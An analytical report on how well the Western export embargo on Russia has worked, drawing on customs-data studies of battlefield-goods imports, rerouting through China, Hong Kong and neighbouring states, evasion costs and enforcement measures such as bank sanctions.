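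The EU imposed its bans in a series of packages. By December 2022 they covered all or part of 2,182 customs codes, from semiconductors to ski suits (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024, *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*).

No customs service can watch that many products closely. In July 2023, seventeen months after the first controls, the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan agreed on a much shorter priority list of 38 codes for goods that Russia wanted for its weapons programmes. The Bureau of Industry and Security later announced seven more codes, and the Common High Priority List now has 50. The top tier consists of integrated circuits, and lower tiers include bearings and machine tools.

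In *Trade Sanctions against Russia*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) estimate that the embargo covered only 33 percent of Russia's earlier imports by value. They also found that the allies' lists of banned goods differed, and that at least half of the trade in the main high-tech categories remained legal.

The embargo is still the best modern test of a broad control backed by many governments. The coalition included most of the world's leading makers of advanced electronics. Russia had ample opportunity to evade the embargo because it had a large economy, open borders with members of its own customs union and friendly relations with China. The records are also unusually good, at least until 2023.

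### A fall of 10 percent, or none

The most quoted figures come from Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024), most of them from the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE). *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* uses Russian customs records of individual shipments to track two groups of goods. "Battlefield goods" are those under the 45 codes then on the priority list, and "critical components" are a wider group defined by 485 finer-grained codes.

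| Period | Battlefield goods, per month | Critical components, per month |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2022 | $1.04 billion | $3.21 billion |
| March to July 2022 | $0.57 billion | $1.69 billion |
| August to December 2022 | $1.04 billion | $2.41 billion |
| January to October 2023 | $0.93 billion | $2.29 billion |

Russia's imports of battlefield goods and critical components both fell by almost half, but the trade in battlefield goods recovered in only about five months. In 2023, imports of battlefield goods were 10.0 percent below their level before the controls, and imports of critical components were 28.8 percent below.

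Even the 10 percent fall may overstate the controls' effect, because the earlier period includes the last three months of 2021, when Russia was stocking up for the war and bought $1.59 billion of battlefield goods a month. Without those months, the earlier average is about $890 million a month, and imports in 2023 were slightly higher than that. The same correction reduces the fall in critical components to about 21 percent.

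The team also traced who was involved at each stage of the trade in battlefield goods in 2023.

| Stage | Coalition countries | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the company behind the product | 43.9% | 41.0% |
| Place of manufacture | 20.9% | 63.1% |
| Final seller to Russia | 9.7% | 38.0% |
| Last place of shipment | 4.8% | 53.2% |

Hong Kong companies made another 30.9 percent of the final sales. A typical American-branded chip might therefore leave an Asian factory, pass to a distributor and reach Russia through a Hong Kong trader without entering the United States.

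Russia's weapons makers seem to have depended on Western parts even more than these shares suggest. Ukrainian officials had documented about 2,800 foreign parts in Russian weapons, of which 95 percent came from companies based in coalition countries and only 4 percent were Chinese. The coalition therefore controlled parts that Russia could not easily replace, but it could not track them after the first sale.

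### Why other studies find a bigger effect

KSE's newer figures look much more favorable to the controls. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports that Russia's imports of high-priority goods fell by more than half for an extended period. Its July edition (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) finds that they are still below the pre-war level and that China now supplies 75 to 85 percent of them, up from 25 to 30 percent before the war.

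The difference comes partly from the data. Russia has stopped publishing detailed customs figures, and the unofficial records are incomplete after 2023, so the trackers rely on other countries' reported sales to Russia. Those countries have reasons to hide such sales, and Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method systematically undercounts evasion. The earlier study is probably more reliable for 2023, but it cannot show what has happened since.

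Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, tried to separate the effect of the bans from the war's other effects. They compared imports from countries that had banned the goods with imports that remained legal, before and after the invasion. Banned imports fell by 55 percent relative to the others. Imports of the same products from friendly countries such as China and Turkey rose by nearly 150 percent, and about two-thirds of that increase was rerouted goods made in the sanctioning countries. Counting all sources, imports of sanctioned products fell by 27 percent through 2023, so rerouting made up for about half of the loss.

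The bans also hurt Russian companies. Those that had depended on the banned imports lost 14 percent of their revenue relative to similar companies, and those in science and technology lost about 20 percent. Companies that had ever done military-related procurement also lost output.

The 27 percent fall covers a much wider range of products than the battlefield goods. Together, the two results suggest that Russia was most successful at replacing the goods its army needed most. *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found the same pattern. Other suppliers fully replaced the lost import volume for 37 percent of all sanctioned products, but for 73 percent of those on the high-priority list.

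### Lost on the way to Armenia

Some of the rerouting was simple. A lorry carrying Austrian goods to Kazakhstan normally crosses Russia. Austrian customs records an export to Kazakhstan, but if the driver unloads in Russia, Kazakh customs never records an import. Chupilkin and colleagues looked for these gaps in the statistics of Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to Russia's customs union. About half of the goods behind the abnormal increase in European exports to the three countries never arrived.

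To test whether sanctions were the cause, the study compared sanctioned goods with other goods, the three neighbours with the rest of the world, and the months before the invasion with the months after. Exports of sanctioned goods to the neighbours rose by an extra 20 to 45 percent. The new routes appeared within two to four months.

This trade replaced only about a tenth of the direct European exports that Russia had lost, despite the attention it drew. China mattered far more. Mainland Chinese suppliers could not fill the gap in two important groups of chips, processors and controllers and a residual customs category of other integrated circuits. Hong Kong took over the coalition's trade in both groups, though the shift was clearer in the residual category. Risinger and Hilgenstock think that many of the chips from Hong Kong could still be coalition products. They cannot confirm it, because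 Hong Kong buys so many electronics from the coalition that Russia's share is too small to detect in the total.

Customs data have other limits. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 percent of Russia's high-priority imports in 2023, publishes no figures by product, and Kazakhstan's figures end in February 2024. Customs codes also don't show whether a chip went into a missile or a washing machine, or whether it was as good as the one it replaced.

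### The price of getting round

Estimates of what evasion costs Russia range from under 50 percent to about 300 percent, mostly because the studies compare different things.

Risinger and Hilgenstock found that in 2025 Russia paid China about 300 percent more for high-priority goods than China's other customers did. But across all suppliers, Russia paid less than 50 percent above world prices for most of the war. Both can be true because Chinese goods usually cost less than the world price. If a part costs $10 on the world market and China normally charges $3, a Russian buyer who pays China $12 is paying 300 percent more than China's other customers and 20 percent more than the world price.

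The 300 percent figure may also include things that are not a penalty. Russia already paid China more than other customers did in 2021, perhaps because it bought better models or smaller quantities.

*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a Bank of Finland study, measured price changes instead. Chinese prices for export-controlled goods sent to Russia rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for similar goods sent elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026). Russia spent 76 percent more on Chinese ball bearings but received 13 percent fewer, so the price of each roughly doubled. Fortune (2025) reported that Turkish prices rose by 25 to 55 percent.

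Emlinger and Lefebvre found an even larger rise of 122 percent for high-priority goods. They attribute most of the general increase in Russia's import prices to sellers taking bigger profits, since transport and insurance added only about 3 percent. They compare prices for the same product from the same country, so their figure excludes any saving from switching to a cheaper supplier.

Emlinger and Lefebvre argue that sanctions can realistically only raise prices, because a partial coalition cannot stop a country from importing. That is reasonable for industry in general, but higher prices are less of an obstacle to making weapons, since quadrupling the price of a $10 chip adds only $30 to the cost of a missile. Machine tools are a larger expense, and Russia pays China a premium of nearly 300 percent for computer-controlled ones, yet they are the only group on the priority list whose imports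 have grown since the controls began.

### What the coalition tried next

Governments blacklisted traders that supplied Russia, but the trade was split among too many sellers for this to have much effect quickly. The largest seller of battlefield goods in 2023, a Hong Kong company, had less than 2 percent of the market. Stopping the top fifteen would have removed about 14 percent of the market, even if nobody had taken over their business. The lists also differed, and some of the main Russian buyers were under American but not European sanctions.

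The EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023 and extended the ban to industrial goods that June. Chupilkin and colleagues found that the abnormal trade with the three neighbours then declined, and that it declined slightly more for dual-use goods. The growing threat of sanctions on intermediaries may have caused part of that decline.

In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2024) argued for this approach in *Using the financial system to enforce export controls*. There are far fewer banks than traders, and losing access to dollars hurts a bank much more than losing one customer.

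The clearest result was in India. India's sales of one group of high-priority electronics to Russia rose from at most about $10 million a month in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. The US Treasury had reportedly sent a warning letter to Indian banks in July, and sales fell to $7 million in September. Malaysia's sales of bearings, optical parts and similar goods also fell, from $20 million in August 2024 to less than $1 million in most months of 2025. It is unclear how much of either trade moved elsewhere.

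Chinese sellers did not raise their prices to Russia immediately after the banking order, though they might have if the order had made payment much harder. American warnings changed behaviour in Central Asia at first, but flows of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia rose in 2025, according to a report described by bne IntelliNews.

The EU has required exporters of certain sensitive goods to forbid resale to Russia in their contracts. BIS asks exporters to have buyers of goods under the nine most important codes sign a certification, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted*. The customs studies do not measure the effect of either. A promise from the first buyer probably does little to keep a part out of Russia when the part changes hands four or five times.

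### What breadth achieved

The embargo largely prevented the kind of redesign that Nvidia used in China, because a chipmaker gains nothing by making a slower chip when the rule covers all integrated circuits. Sellers could still lie about what a product was, for example by declaring a banned non-medical X-ray machine as a legal dental one. Chupilkin and colleagues found some signs of this, but it does not seem to have mattered much overall.

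Most of the embargoed goods were far harder to track than AI servers, and the embargo's breadth did not make tracking them easier. A server of the kind in the American smuggling cases costs about $280,000, uses several kilowatts of power and comes from one of a few manufacturers, which could in principle ask where it is. The same money would buy 28,000 ordinary chips at $10 each from any of thousands of distributors, and nobody can check a year later whether those chips are still in the right country.

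Ordinary parts also let smugglers spread their risk, since losing one parcel hardly matters. Risinger and colleagues contrast the dummy servers used in the AI cases with Russia's more routine trade, which depends on many suppliers and, above all, on countries that do not apply the controls.

In one respect, though, Russia is worse off than a Chinese AI laboratory. A smuggled AI server can work for years, but a missile destroys its chips when it explodes. Russia has to keep buying chips, so pressure on a bank or a trading route can still hurt it years into the embargo.

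The embargo worked best on the most specialised parts. Before the war, Russia bought most of its top-tier integrated circuits from the Netherlands, about $20 million a month in 2021. Hong Kong is now the main source, but its reported sales hardly make up for the lost Dutch supply. Russia easily replaced its supply of static converters, a much more ordinary product that changes one form of electrical current into another. China supplied 95 percent of Russia's reported imports of them in 2025.

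### A coalition that has held

Almost all the changes to these controls have made them stricter. Mondaq (2025), a legal news service, listed American restrictions on Russia still in place in December 2025. The EU agreed its 21st package of sanctions in July 2026. In August 2026, KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026) described the overall structure as "largely unchanged", with some progress against evasion. It attributed the lack of bolder action to the war in Iran, which had disrupted energy supplies and made governments reluctant to restrict Russian oil and gas further.

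The technology controls have faced less pressure because so little money depends on them. Even before 2022, Russia bought an almost negligible share of the coalition's exports of high-priority goods, so most manufacturers had little reason to lobby against them. Nvidia had much more to lose in China. But exporters in Russia's neighbours, including Poland, Finland and the Baltic states, relied more on Russian customers. They were generally slower to break off trade and more likely to redirect it to members of Russia's customs union, although their governments were among Ukraine's firmest supporters.

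The war has also helped hold the coalition together, because few politicians want to defend selling parts for missiles that are hitting Ukrainian cities. If the fighting stops, companies will be able to argue that the reason for the controls has gone.
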